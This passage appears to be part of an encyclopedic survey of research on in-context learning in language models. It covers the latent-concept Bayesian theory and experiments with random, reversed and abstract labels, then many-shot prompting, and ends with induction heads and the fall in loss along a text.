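In GINC, each hidden state combines an entity with a property, much as "Einstein" might combine with "nationality". There are ten of each, and a table shared by all concepts maps every combination to a token, which is a meaningless string such as "aw". The entity usually stays the same from one step to the next, while the concept controls the order of the properties. Xie and colleagues used five concepts to generate 1,000 documents with about 10 million tokens in total. Their prompts had up to 64 demonstrations, each 3 to 10 tokens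 long, and the model had to supply the last token of a further example.

Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations, in both transformers and LSTMs. It did not rise when all the training documents came from a single concept, which left the model nothing to infer. Models trained on random transitions, where every pair of tokens occurred but documents had no underlying concept, did not learn in context either. This is good evidence that the hidden concepts caused in-context learning in GINC. In a third test, a model trained on the normal data failed on prompts from five new concepts.

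The results also varied in ways that the theory does not explain. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 demonstrations of length 10, the accuracies were:

| Network | Loss on new documents | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% |

Xie and colleagues emphasize that the 16-layer transformer did better on prompts than the 12-layer one at the same loss, but that difference is within the margin of error and disappears with a vocabulary of 150. The LSTM is stronger evidence that networks that predict the training text about equally well can differ a lot on prompts. It predicted new documents slightly worse than the larger transformers but was much better at using demonstrations. Xie and colleagues suggest that this may be because an LSTM resembles a hidden Markov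 model more closely.

Models trained on GINC also showed two oddities of GPT-3. Reordering the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In a version of GINC with more predictable transitions, accuracy was lower with a few demonstrations than with none, though it could recover as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unfamiliar structure distracts the model at first, which would also fit the fact that GPT-3 scored lower on LAMBADA with one solved example than with none.

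They ran one small test on GPT-3 itself, using short LAMBADA passages. GPT-3 got 69.8% right with five short demonstrations and 70.7% with five about twice as long. Repeating the five short ones to match that length gave 69.6%, while ten different short ones gave 71.4%. The results fall in the order the theory predicts, but the differences are too small to be strong evidence.

### Tasks that were not in the training text

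If a prompt can only select among learned tasks, a model should fail at a task absent from its training data. The small transformers trained on GINC did fail, but large language models often don't. The Stanford AI Lab post describes an artificial task in which GPT-3 had to label sports as animals, vegetables as sports, and so on, and did so almost perfectly.

Li, Hou and colleagues (2024) tested this more systematically in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* They took three text classification datasets and replaced the answers in the demonstrations with other strings, so the resulting task was very unlikely to have occurred in pretraining. With few demonstrations, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 2 scored close to chance. With more, its score rose above 80%, and on two of the datasets it eventually matched the score with normal answers.

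They then altered the text of the inputs and left the answers unchanged. LLaMA 2 scored at or below chance no matter how many demonstrations it got. A simple statistical classifier trained on the same examples scored about 50%, against 41% for guessing, so the examples did contain something to learn. A general-purpose learning procedure should have handled both changes. Li and colleagues conclude that the model composes tasks it already knows, for instance by classifying a review as usual and then translating the label into the new string. Scrambled inputs would prevent the first step.

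The Stanford AI Lab post had suggested a similar fix, in which concepts are made up of several hidden variables. A model could then combine a familiar meaning with a familiar operation, such as swapping or copying, even if the two had never occurred together. This is plausible, and the reversed labels in the worked example are such a combination. It also makes the theory harder to test, because as more combinations count as "already learned", fewer results could show that a model had learned something new.

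Some of the disagreement is about the word "learning". Sewon Min, who studied demonstrations with random labels, said in an interview included in The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context* that if learning means gaining a new ability, it has to involve gradient updates. By that definition, no experiment with fixed weights could show learning.

The formula can cover more than a short list of familiar tasks. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) calls the latent-concept theory prominent and uses "concept" for anything hidden that helps with prediction, from a writing style to the coefficients of a linear function. A model that infers those coefficients from examples is choosing among infinitely many functions. This is Bayesian inference, but most people would also call it learning the function. So evidence that a model is Bayesian is not necessarily evidence that it only recognizes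 tasks.

### Is real text such a mixture, and would it matter?

The Gradient reports that the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár objected that Xie and colleagues had made very strong assumptions about how the task in a prompt relates to the training mixture. He also thought their task was closer to completing a sequence than to classifying something. In GINC, the right answer is indeed the most likely next token under the concept, so demonstrations and training documents follow the same rules by construction. Those documents are generated by hidden Markov models, unlike real web pages.

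Later theorists have nevertheless kept the assumption because it is easy to work with. *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023), for example, gives each task its own hidden Markov model and merges them into one large model. The Stanford AI Lab post defends the assumption by arguing that real documents have long-range coherence, since the sentences of a news report share a topic and a page of frequently asked questions keeps alternating between question and answer. The GINC experiments show that such coherence can be enough to produce in-context learning. The post lists as an open question whether it is the main cause in models trained on web text.

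The Gradient also reported an objection from Gabriel Poesia that applies even if the assumptions are true. A Bayesian predictor would make the fewest possible errors, but a model could make equally few errors without working the same way. The number of errors depends only on the top answer, and two models can give the same top answer while assigning quite different probabilities.

If a model predicts the mixture perfectly, its outputs satisfy the formula as a matter of probability theory, whatever happens in its layers, so the formula does not show how the model computes them. If the fit is only very good, the outputs may not satisfy the formula on lists of unrelated demonstrations, because such lists are rare in the training text and hardly affect the average loss. The results for the LSTM and the transformers on GINC show that this is a practical concern.

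### Testing for Bayesian consistency

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether a model's predictions are consistent with one another in the way Bayesian predictions must be. This test avoids assumptions about the training text. They applied it to data whose order carries no information, such as repeated tosses of one coin.

Suppose that a model has seen 50 tosses and predicts the next. Now let the model generate 25 more tosses itself, add them to the prompt and predict again. The invented tosses contain no new information about the coin. A Bayesian who regards the order as irrelevant may therefore change the prediction in any single run, but the average over many runs must stay the same. Falck and colleagues call this the martingale property. In symbols, for all $n$ and $k$,

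$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid Z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid Z_{1:n})$$

where $Z_{1:n}$ are the observations so far.

They tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. On coin tosses with 25 generated observations, most results stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reference model, and GPT-4 was the main exception. With 100, deviations were more common. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a made-up medical task written in words. In a separate test on coin tosses, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly with additional data than a Bayesian model's would, while GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

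Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They also discuss a possible reason for failures over long runs that would not count against the Bayesian theory. A model with a 1% chance of departing from the task at each step will do so at least once in 22% of 25-step runs and 63% of 100-step runs. They therefore concentrated on short runs, and the failures on bell-curve data occurred at only 50 steps. They suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have done worse than GPT-3 on coin tosses because they were further trained to follow instructions.

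These failures are evidence against the claim that language models treat such data as a statistician would, but weaker evidence against Xie and colleagues' theory. Token order matters in a hidden Markov model, so even a perfect Bayesian predictor for their mixture of such models would generally violate the martingale property. A Bayesian predictor trained on ordinary text might likewise assign some probability to a string of heads and tails having a pattern. The test rules out only a Bayesian predictor that is certain order is irrelevant. It is easier to check whether small transformers trained on regression problems make Bayesian predictions, because the experimenter chooses the prior. Whether they do depends on the training data.

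### Fitting belief updates to large models

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether a simple equation for changing beliefs predicts how a large model responds to demonstrations. They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B, a model that Meta had trained to follow instructions. The demonstrations answered yes-or-no questions as a particular character would, such as a narcissist or someone who thinks that life has no meaning. The model gave such answers a low probability at first. As the number of demonstrations increased to 128, the probability rose slowly, then quickly, and then leveled off.

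They combined this with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to push its answers toward some behavior. Their equation for the odds that the model will answer in character is

$$\log(\text{odds}) = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the prior, $m$ the strength of the steering and $N$ the number of demonstrations. The constants $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ come from fitting the equation to the model's behavior. Steering thus acts like a change in the prior, while demonstrations act like evidence.

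In the worked example, every demonstration counts equally, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0$. Bigelow and colleagues needed a positive $\alpha$, which makes each additional demonstration count for less than the one before. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = \ln 4$, the switch to reversed labels in the example would take 11 demonstrations instead of four.

When they fitted the equation on some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's behavior at the others, the correlation between predicted and actual behavior was 0.98. They got similar values for Llama-3.1-70B and for two models from other companies. A test with permuted labels for financial news gave a correlation of 0.96, though the model needed many more demonstrations for this task than for the characters.

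An S-shaped curve with fitted constants would match many gradual changes, Bayesian or not, so the correlations alone prove little. The discount on later demonstrations also fits poorly with a strictly Bayesian account, in which independent pieces of evidence should keep their full weight. Bigelow and colleagues introduced the discount because earlier researchers had observed that pattern in language models. $b$ is estimated from the model's answers, and nobody has compared it with how common such characters are in the training text.

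The way steering and demonstrations combine is better evidence. If both change the same log odds, a given amount of steering should replace a predictable number of demonstrations. The equation's predictions of how many demonstrations it would take to switch the model's answers had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed numbers. This held only for moderate steering. Very strong steering pushed the answers toward chance, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. The equation also fits averages over many prompts better than individual responses, so a model could follow it on average and still respond to a particular list of demonstrations in a way that is inconsistent with Bayesian inference.

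## Experiments with random and reversed labels

Few-shot accuracy depends heavily on details of the prompt that have little to do with the task. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters four labeled movie reviews and varied only their order. Its accuracy on new reviews ranged from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%. A good order for one model can be bad for another. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found an order of four examples that gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next smaller one.

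The choice of demonstrations also affects accuracy. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-3 on 100 factual questions. It got 46% right when the prompt contained the ten training questions most similar to the one being asked, and 31% with the ten least similar. Order has remained a problem in later models. *Order Matters* (2025) reports that good demonstrations often give poor results when they are badly ordered, and that universally good orders are hard to find.

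Zhao and colleagues traced much of the instability to biases toward particular labels. GPT-3 tended to repeat labels that were frequent in the prompt or came near its end, and it favored words common in ordinary text. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, it answered "negative" almost 90% of the time. They also tried 15 prompt formats. Some worked better on average, but in all of them accuracy still varied a lot with the demonstrations.

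"Calibrate Before Use" (2021) measured a prompt's bias by replacing the new review with "N/A". After one positive and one negative demonstration, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8% for "N/A". The paper's correction divides each label's probability by its probability for "N/A". If a real review gets 60% for "positive" and 40% for "negative", the results are 0.97 and 1.05, so the corrected answer is "negative". The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. With one prompt, GPT-3 called too many reviews positive. Raising the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 68% would have made it 94% accurate, so its uncorrected accuracy understated how well it could tell the reviews apart.

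### What wrong labels can show

The labels in these prompts were all correct. To tell task recognition from task learning, researchers made them wrong. For reviews, a model that did only one of the two should answer as follows:

| Labels in the prompt | Model that only recognizes the task | Model that only learns from the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct answers | Correct answers |
| Random | Correct answers | Guesses |
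| Reversed | Correct answers | Reversed answers |
| Unrelated, such as "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive | Guesses | Correct answers in the new labels |

A real model may do some of both.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known experiment with random labels in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, including GPT-3, using two methods for each. The direct method, which is the usual one, picks the most probable label given the new input, while the channel method picks the label that makes the new input most probable. They used 16 classification and 10 multiple-choice datasets, but ran the two largest models on only six of these. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations.

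Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points compared with correct labels. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Models still did much better with randomly labeled demonstrations than with none.

When there are only two labels, a random one is right half the time, so Min and colleagues also tried labels that were always wrong. The classification score of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, fell by nearly 10 points but stayed above its score with no demonstrations. In multiple choice, demonstrations with wrong answers gave 97% of the benefit of correct ones.

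### What else the demonstrations provide

If correct labels contribute so little, the benefit must come from something else in the demonstrations. Min and colleagues removed three other features in turn: the kind of text in the inputs, the set of possible labels, and the format that pairs each input with a label. They tested GPT-J and MetaICL (a version of GPT-2 further trained to use demonstrations) on nine datasets. The second and third changes in the table start from prompts whose labels were already random.

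| Change to the demonstrations | What it removes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels from the right set | Correct pairing | 0 to 5 points lower |
| Random sentences from another corpus as inputs | The usual kind of input | 3 to 16 points lower, except for MetaICL with the direct method |
| Random English words as labels | The set of possible labels | 5 to 16 points lower with the direct method, at most 2 with the channel method |
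| Only inputs, or only labels | The format | Close to having no demonstrations, or worse |

The channel method depends little on examples that show the possible labels because it doesn't generate a label. The format mattered in both methods. With the direct method, MetaICL kept 95% of its improvement in classification when the prompt paired random sentences with random labels from the right set. The same labels helped much less without the sentences.

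These results fit the theory that a prompt selects a task already learned, but they support it less strongly than the small average drop suggests. On a set of financial news sentences, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. Several models using the direct method were also not significantly better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, as Min and colleagues note, so wrong labels could not lower their scores much.

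"Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations" (2022) concluded that whether the models learned depends on the definition of "learning". If it means picking up the relation between inputs and labels from the demonstrations, the findings suggested that the models did not learn new tasks. If it includes adapting to a task's inputs, labels and format and predicting better as a result, the models did learn.

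### Differences between datasets

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that an average over many datasets hides large effects on some of them. They varied the percentage $s$ of correct labels in the prompt and fitted a straight line to the results:

$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

Yoo and colleagues call the slope $\beta_1$ the sensitivity to labels. In their own set-up, the average sensitivity across 17 classification datasets was as high as 0.309. At that rate, a prompt with only half its labels correct would score about 15 points lower than one with all its labels correct, several times the drop that Min and colleagues had reported. The two groups used different prompts and scoring. Min and colleagues used a score that weights rare and common labels equally, while Yoo and colleagues mainly used accuracy.

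Sensitivity ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, the value for a hate speech dataset. Hate speech datasets often contain far more examples of one label than of the other, so corrupting the labels also changes how often each one appears in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues had found a bias toward frequent labels, so this change could affect the answers even if the model ignored which label was paired with which input. Yoo and colleagues therefore repeated the test on unbalanced datasets with equal numbers of each label in the demonstrations. Sensitivity fell but was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for the larger GPT-NeoX.

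They proposed a second measure because a drop of 5 points means little if demonstrations add 40 points and a lot if they add 6. It gives the share of the improvement that depends on correct labels:

$$\text{GLER}=\frac{y_{\text{correct}}-y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{correct}}-y_{\text{none}}}$$

The three $y$ values are the accuracies with correct labels, with random labels and without demonstrations. If these are 80%, 70% and 50%, one third of the improvement depends on correct labels.

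Sensitivity to wrong labels was low mostly on tasks where the models barely beat guessing. This explains much of the disagreement, because an average that includes many such tasks makes labels look less important than they are on tasks the models can do. Models were also less sensitive to wrong labels when the channel method was used to get answers than when the direct method was used.

### Larger models and reversed labels

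With reversed labels, a model that recognizes the task and one that follows the demonstrations should give opposite answers. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) used this difference to compare models of different sizes. Their prompts had 16 demonstrations per label, and they scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the reversed labels perfectly would score 0%.

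OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% when all of them were reversed. Small models changed their answers little and often stayed above 50%. Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override knowledge from pretraining emerges as models get larger. Their best evidence comes from Google's PaLM models, which share their training data and differ only in size. Comparisons across model families are less convincing. Wei and colleagues counted the largest GPT-3 model as small, despite its 175 billion parameters, because it behaved like the small models and dropped only to about 50%, so the link with size is partly circular.

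They also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored no better than chance, while the one with 540 billion scored well above it.

Fine-tuning PaLM to follow instructions had mixed effects. The resulting model, Flan-PaLM, did better than PaLM with the labels "foo" and "bar", and its smallest version nearly matched a PaLM model almost eight times its size. But it was worse at following reversed labels. Accuracy was measured against the usual labels, so a model that followed the reversed ones would score below chance. PaLM scored as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance. Jerry Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on labels with their usual meanings strengthened the model's reliance on those meanings more than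 its ability to learn from input-label pairs.

A model that follows reversed labels is using the pairing of inputs and labels. It may still only be selecting among tasks it has already learned, since the Bayesian theory also predicts a switch to reversed answers after enough demonstrations.

### Separating recognition from learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tried to measure task recognition and task learning separately. They used random labels to measure recognition, and numbers, letters or symbols as labels, without any instructions, to measure learning. They randomly reassigned the symbols to labels for every prompt so that models could not rely on existing associations, such as their tendency to associate 0 with "negative". They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters on 16 classification datasets.

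With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about ten points after eight demonstrations. With abstract labels, small models mostly did worse than with random ones, and extra demonstrations did not help them. Among large models, accuracy with abstract labels rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations. After 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct ordinary ones. LLaMA also improved, but it still did worse with abstract labels than with correct ordinary ones.

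Pan and colleagues conclude that small models are capable of recognition, which improves little with size, while learning emerges in large models. This reconciles much of the earlier evidence, because Min and colleagues ran most of their experiments with 16 demonstrations on models of at most 13 billion parameters. The evidence about recognition is less clear, since random labels create misleading pairs, which should do more harm to a model that learns better from pairs. Recognition could therefore improve with size while the harm from false labels grows, leaving accuracy flat.

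The test with abstract labels has a limit too. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might map the new symbols back to concepts it learned in pretraining, which could count as an advanced form of task recognition. Li and colleagues later argued that LLaMA 2 does map symbols this way.

The two abilities may also interfere with each other. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked both during pretraining and found that they compete, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning overall. Two small models combined adaptively outperformed a single model with more than twice as many parameters.

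### Effects that accuracy misses

In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) examined the models' predicted probabilities as well as accuracy, because accuracy depends only on the top answer. They tested LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and Falcon models on nine classification tasks, with every number of demonstrations from zero to the most that would fit in the context window.

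When a model could do the task at all, random labels almost always made its predictions worse. For the largest LLaMA 2 model, the average loss on the correct label rose by 0.51 on movie reviews, which corresponds to a probability about 40% lower, and by 0.80 on news topics. Among the Falcon models, random labels on movie reviews noticeably reduced accuracy only in the 40-billion-parameter version. Judged by accuracy alone, the other Falcon models would have seemed to largely ignore the labels.

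Kossen and colleagues give this as one reason why Min and colleagues found so little effect. They add that the effect of random labels grows with the number of demonstrations and with model size, and that Min and colleagues had tested only one model with more than 20 billion parameters. Near-chance performance on some tasks may also have contributed, as Yoo and colleagues had argued.

To test the models on a task that could not have been in the training data, two of the researchers used their own private messages. The model had to identify which of the two had written each message. Pretraining could have taught it that people differ in style, but not how these two wrote. All the models except one small Falcon model did better than chance, and larger LLaMA 2 models did better than smaller ones. This is some of the most direct evidence that a pretrained model can learn a new relation between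 inputs and labels from its prompt.

Kossen and colleagues also found that models given reversed labels learned to predict them better than chance but remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and that the gap stopped shrinking as the prompt filled up. They took this as evidence that demonstrations cannot fully overcome preferences from pretraining. Telling the model that the labels were reversed helped only at first. Labels such as "A" and "B" took more demonstrations to learn than ordinary labels and fewer than reversed ones, as one would expect if the models had no prior preference about them.

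The findings of Kossen and colleagues contradict those of Jerry Wei and colleagues in two ways, since small models did respond to reversed labels and large ones did not completely override their preferences. Much of the disagreement is about what "override" means. Jerry Wei and colleagues used the word for an accuracy below 50%, while Kossen and colleagues required predictions to become as certain as they are with ordinary labels. Predictions that seemed to plateau might also have still been slowly approaching that certainty when the prompt ended.

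In another experiment, Kossen and colleagues switched the labels partway through the prompt. They showed equal numbers of ordinary and reversed demonstrations, with the ordinary ones first, the reversed ones first, or the two alternating. A learner that gave each example equal weight would have made the same predictions in all three cases, but the models leaned toward whichever labeling rule came last. Zhao and colleagues had described a different recency effect, in which GPT-3 repeated a recent label.

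### Prompts with many more demonstrations

Later models accept prompts long enough to hold hundreds of demonstrations. Researchers call using this many demonstrations many-shot prompting. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro classified images 17% more accurately on average with many demonstrations than with none. That figure uses the best number of demonstrations for each dataset, which somewhat favors many-shot prompting.

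Comparing many demonstrations with a few gives better evidence of learning, because a few are usually enough to show the format and the possible labels. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, Gemini's accuracy was 31% higher at its best than with ten demonstrations, so it probably used the additional ones to learn how the images correspond to labels. On a dataset about drug molecules, neither model had a large, consistent gain.

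The type of task matters for text as well. In *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (2024), Gemini improved steadily with more demonstrations at classifying dialogue and working out dates, but not at tracking seven objects as they changed places. The demonstrations gave only the answer to each question, which may be why adding more did not help with a task that takes many steps of reasoning.

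By 2026 there was good evidence that language models can learn numerical rules, as well as labels, from prompts. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports strong performance on new functions of several variables. The models' predictions tended to favor rough functions when there were few variables and smooth ones when there were many, whereas people seem to expect smooth functions in both cases. Further training could shift these tendencies. It is not yet clear how far the results apply to everyday uses such as an unfamiliar programming task.

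### When correct demonstrations lower accuracy

Demonstrations can also do harm when they are all correct. In *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 problems that it could solve with a standard scientific formula. In one, the model gets a few temperature readings from a cooling object and has to predict when the object will reach a certain temperature. It can recall Newton's law of cooling, use the readings to work out the room temperature and the cooling rate, and calculate the answer. Or it can estimate the answer from a pattern in the demonstrations.

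Each of five fields had 12 such tasks. Jang and colleagues ran every task 50 times with no demonstrations and 50 times with ten. The demonstrations came from the same formula as the question but showed only the inputs and the answer. Another model, GPT-4o, then sorted the written solutions by method and agreed with human judges on 96% of a sample. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 was right and how often it used the formula throughout.

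| Field | Accuracy, none | Accuracy, ten | Formula used, none | Formula used, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 88.3% | 72.7% | 100.0% | 80.3% |
| Chemistry | 66.0% | 59.8% | 91.8% | 81.3% |
| Physics | 85.0% | 85.2% | 99.8% | 93.8% |
| Biology | 71.2% | 72.5% | 87.8% | 74.7% |
| Geoscience | 55.3% | 68.7% | 85.7% | 65.7% |

With demonstrations, overall accuracy fell only from 73.2% to 71.8%, because large gains and losses in different fields nearly cancelled out. The model used formulas less often in every field. In one economics problem about two competing firms, it calculated the correct total output but then used the two closest demonstrations to estimate the benefit to consumers, and got 1,544.8 instead of 1,481.5. Even a single demonstration lowered accuracy in economics to 76.4%. Three other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3, also did worse in economics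 and better in geoscience with demonstrations.

Jang and colleagues describe this as a competition between recalling knowledge and fitting a pattern, and relate it to Pan and colleagues' distinction between recognition and learning. The demonstrations made models less likely to use formulas they knew, but Jang and colleagues' figures suggest that this change explains only part of the results. Among solutions that still used the formula throughout, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 78.2% in economics and rose from 54.1% to 71.6% in geoscience. In geoscience, GPT-5.2 had often recalled the right formula but applied it with the wrong convention for its parameters, and the demonstrations apparently helped it find the right convention.

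### Correct answers without the correct rule

A model that labels new examples correctly may still be unable to state the rule that determines the labels. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) tested this in *Beyond Prediction* with invented rules about attributes that can be low, medium or high. For example, a rule might require only that two particular attributes be high. The 100 or 200 demonstrations in each prompt were consistent with only one rule, so ambiguous evidence could not explain a wrong answer. They asked four models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, to label new examples and, separately, to state the rule.

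The models often labeled new examples accurately but stated the wrong rule. They tended to include irrelevant attributes and to allow too many levels for the relevant ones. Telling them which attributes and levels mattered helped considerably, but adding one plausible, unnecessary level to this information could undo much of the benefit.

Part of the gap arises because the second test is strict. Suppose the rule is "A and B must both be high", and a model states "A must be high, and B must be medium or high". The two rules disagree on only one of the nine combinations of A and B. On a test with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and all negative combinations equally common, the model's rule would classify about 94% of examples correctly. On the second test, it would still count as a complete failure to recover the concept.

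A model could also use a rule that it cannot state, just as people can speak a language fluently without being able to explain its grammar. Liu, Wan and Liu found that asking the models to reason before answering did not reliably improve the rules they stated. Fine-tuning the models both to state rules and to label examples did improve the stated rules, without making the labels less accurate. The improvement carried over to kinds of rules that were not in the fine-tuning data.

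## Induction heads and the fall of loss along a text

The experiments with random and reversed labels all treat in-context learning as doing a task from demonstrations. But a language model also uses its prompt when the prompt is ordinary text without demonstrations. For example, a surname in a news report is hard to predict the first time it appears and much easier after that. The other description of in-context learning, the fall in token loss along a text, covers such cases.

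### Loss at each position

Kaplan and colleagues measured this fall as part of their research on how loss depends on model size. They plotted the average loss at each of the 1,024 positions in the context window. For a model of a given size, it roughly followed a power law,

$$L(T) \approx c\,T^{-a}$$

where $T$ is the position and the constants $c$ and $a$ differ between models. Each doubling of the preceding text then lowers the loss by the same percentage, which is about 5% if $a$ is 0.08. The loss keeps falling along the text, but more and more slowly. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that this pattern might come from language itself, where correlations between distant words also seem to follow power laws, or from the design and training of the models.

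They also found that LSTMs predicted early tokens as well as transformers did but did worse on later tokens in the window. Larger transformers had larger exponents, which suggests that they need less text to recognize a pattern. During training, models learned to use nearby text before distant text. Fairly small models trained on eight-token windows predicted the very first tokens better than the largest 1,024-token models did, because the small models could devote all their capacity to those tokens.

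### The in-context learning score

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic measured in-context learning by the fall in loss along a text rather than by few-shot accuracy, although several of them, including Tom Brown and Ben Mann, had co-written the GPT-3 paper. They considered falling loss more general because it covers every way a model adapts to its context, whether or not the context consists of repeated examples, and does not depend on which tasks the experimenters choose.

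"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" acknowledges that its measure, the fall in average loss along a text, does not isolate specific behaviors. A lower loss late in a text could come from repeating names, matching the author's style or working out a task from a list of examples.

Their in-context learning score compares two positions:

$$\text{score} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

where $L_{50}$ and $L_{500}$ are the average losses at the 50th and 500th tokens. They also write the subtraction the other way round, which makes the same improvement a negative number, but the size of the drop is what matters. By the 50th token, the language and the type of document are usually clear, and the 500th is near the end of the 512-token excerpts they used. They call the choice somewhat arbitrary and report that other positions lead to the same conclusions.

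After training, nearly all their models scored about 0.4 nats. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, so a difference of 0.4 nats corresponds to a probability ratio of $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5. On average, the model gives the correct token a probability about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50, for instance 30% instead of 20%.

The improvement need not be spread evenly across tokens. If the model raised its probability for one token in ten from 1% to 55% and predicted the others as well as before, the average loss would also fall by 0.4 nats. So a mechanism that helps a lot on a few tokens, such as repeated names, could account for the whole score.

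### A circuit that copies what came next

The mechanism Olsson and colleagues had in mind came from earlier research at Anthropic. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues tried to work out from the weights how transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks make their predictions. In the two-layer models they found what they called induction heads, each of which depends on a head in the layer below.

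An example is the text "Ask Nurse Petrova because Nurse", with each word treated as one token. At first, the vector at each position represents only the token there and its place in the text. A *previous-token head* in the first layer then attends from each position to the one before, which means it gives the earlier position most of the weight in its average. It adds information about the earlier token to the vector at the current position.

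| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask | start of text |
| 2 | Nurse | "Ask" |
| 3 | Petrova | "Nurse" |
| 4 | because | "Petrova" |
| 5 | Nurse | "because" |

The induction head is in the second layer. Its query at position 5 represents the current token, "Nurse". Its keys represent what the previous-token head added, so the key at position 3 also represents "Nurse". The two match, so the head attends to position 3. The value there represents the token itself, "Petrova", so the head's output makes "Petrova" more probable as the next token. If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has almost no effect.

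This rule works for any tokens, including ones that never occur together in normal text. Elhage and colleagues tested it on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of ordinary language doesn't help. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

Elhage and colleagues also checked the weights by multiplying the matrices along paths through the network to get two tables. One shows how strongly each token matches every token, and the other shows how much attending to a token changes the probability of every token. If tokens mostly match and promote themselves, these tables should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and for the induction heads they did. They regard this as strong evidence of copying but not proof.

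These heads do more than follow the simple rule. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research found the same circuit in two-layer models and replaced parts of it with idealized versions. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, he reported that an idealized previous-token head made up for 99% of the increase in loss that removing the original head would cause. An induction head that followed only the simple rule made up for about 65%. Letting it also match pairs of tokens added another 10 percentage points, which left about a quarter unexplained.

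### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the matching score between two positions can depend only on the two tokens and their positions. The vector at position 3 contains "Petrova" but nothing about the "Nurse" before it, so a head at position 5 cannot detect that "Petrova" came after "Nurse" unless an earlier layer has moved that information to position 3.

One-layer models instead learn what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, in which one earlier token and the current token together make a third more probable. If "keep" appeared earlier, for example, the current token "in" can make "mind" more probable. Because separate sets of weights determine where a head attends and what it outputs, a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote the errors "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

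Ten of the 12 heads in their one-layer model did a good deal of copying. But they copied a token only where statistics learned in training suggested it could plausibly follow the current one. They had no information about what had followed the current token earlier in the text.

An induction head can also be built without two layers, or with a different two-layer circuit. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of the latter in GPT-2, whose vectors contain each token's position number. In this circuit, an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position number. The induction head then attends to the position right after that one.

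### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues asked whether induction heads also produce most of the fall in loss in large models. They trained or collected 34 transformers and examined saved copies from different points in training. The small models had one to six layers, with or without feed-forward blocks, and the large ones had 13 million to 13 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues used these models to make six arguments, which they describe as a circumstantial case.

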